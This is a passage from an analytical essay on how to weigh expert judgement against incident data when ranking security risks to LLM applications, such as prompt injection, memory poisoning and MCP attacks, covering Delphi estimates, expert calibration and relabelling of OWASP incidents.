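Analysts who rely on expert judgement would expect the incident record to miss memory poisoning and attacks through MCP, just as the depot's log misses truck strikes. Their case is strongest for prompt injection, because security specialists understand how the attack works and can demonstrate it. By the same standard, the Delphi estimates deserve less trust, because shifts in power over five years depend on governments, markets and elections, which nobody understands in the local, well-tested way that an engineer understands rusting steel.

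Those who prefer to score experts before combining their judgements would object that nobody scored the 29 practitioners, so there was no basis for giving their vote three-quarters of the weight. They could ask each practitioner to predict, with a 90% range, how many flaws of each kind the vulnerability databases will list in the next three months. The actual counts would be known soon enough to set weights for the next list. The Delphi panel could have answered similar questions about benchmarks and revenue. Those questions would reveal overconfidence, but they might be poor seed questions for catastrophes, because predicting a test score requires different knowledge from predicting a war.

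Analysts who want to test judgement against data would treat the OWASP comparison as unfinished. They would have a second person label perhaps 300 incidents without seeing the models' votes, enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about six percentage points. They would also record how much harm each incident caused and how many applications were exposed to it. They would treat the Delphi probabilities as hypotheses, and Todd's results as a warning that a whole field can be wrong in the same direction.

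How much of this work is worth paying for depends on what a company is building. The dispute over memory poisoning and MCP doesn't matter to a company whose chatbot has no stored memory and cannot use outside tools. A company that can afford to defend against only one of prompt injection and misinformation has more reason to find out which ranking fits its product. It can start by attacking a test copy of the product, without waiting for a better database.
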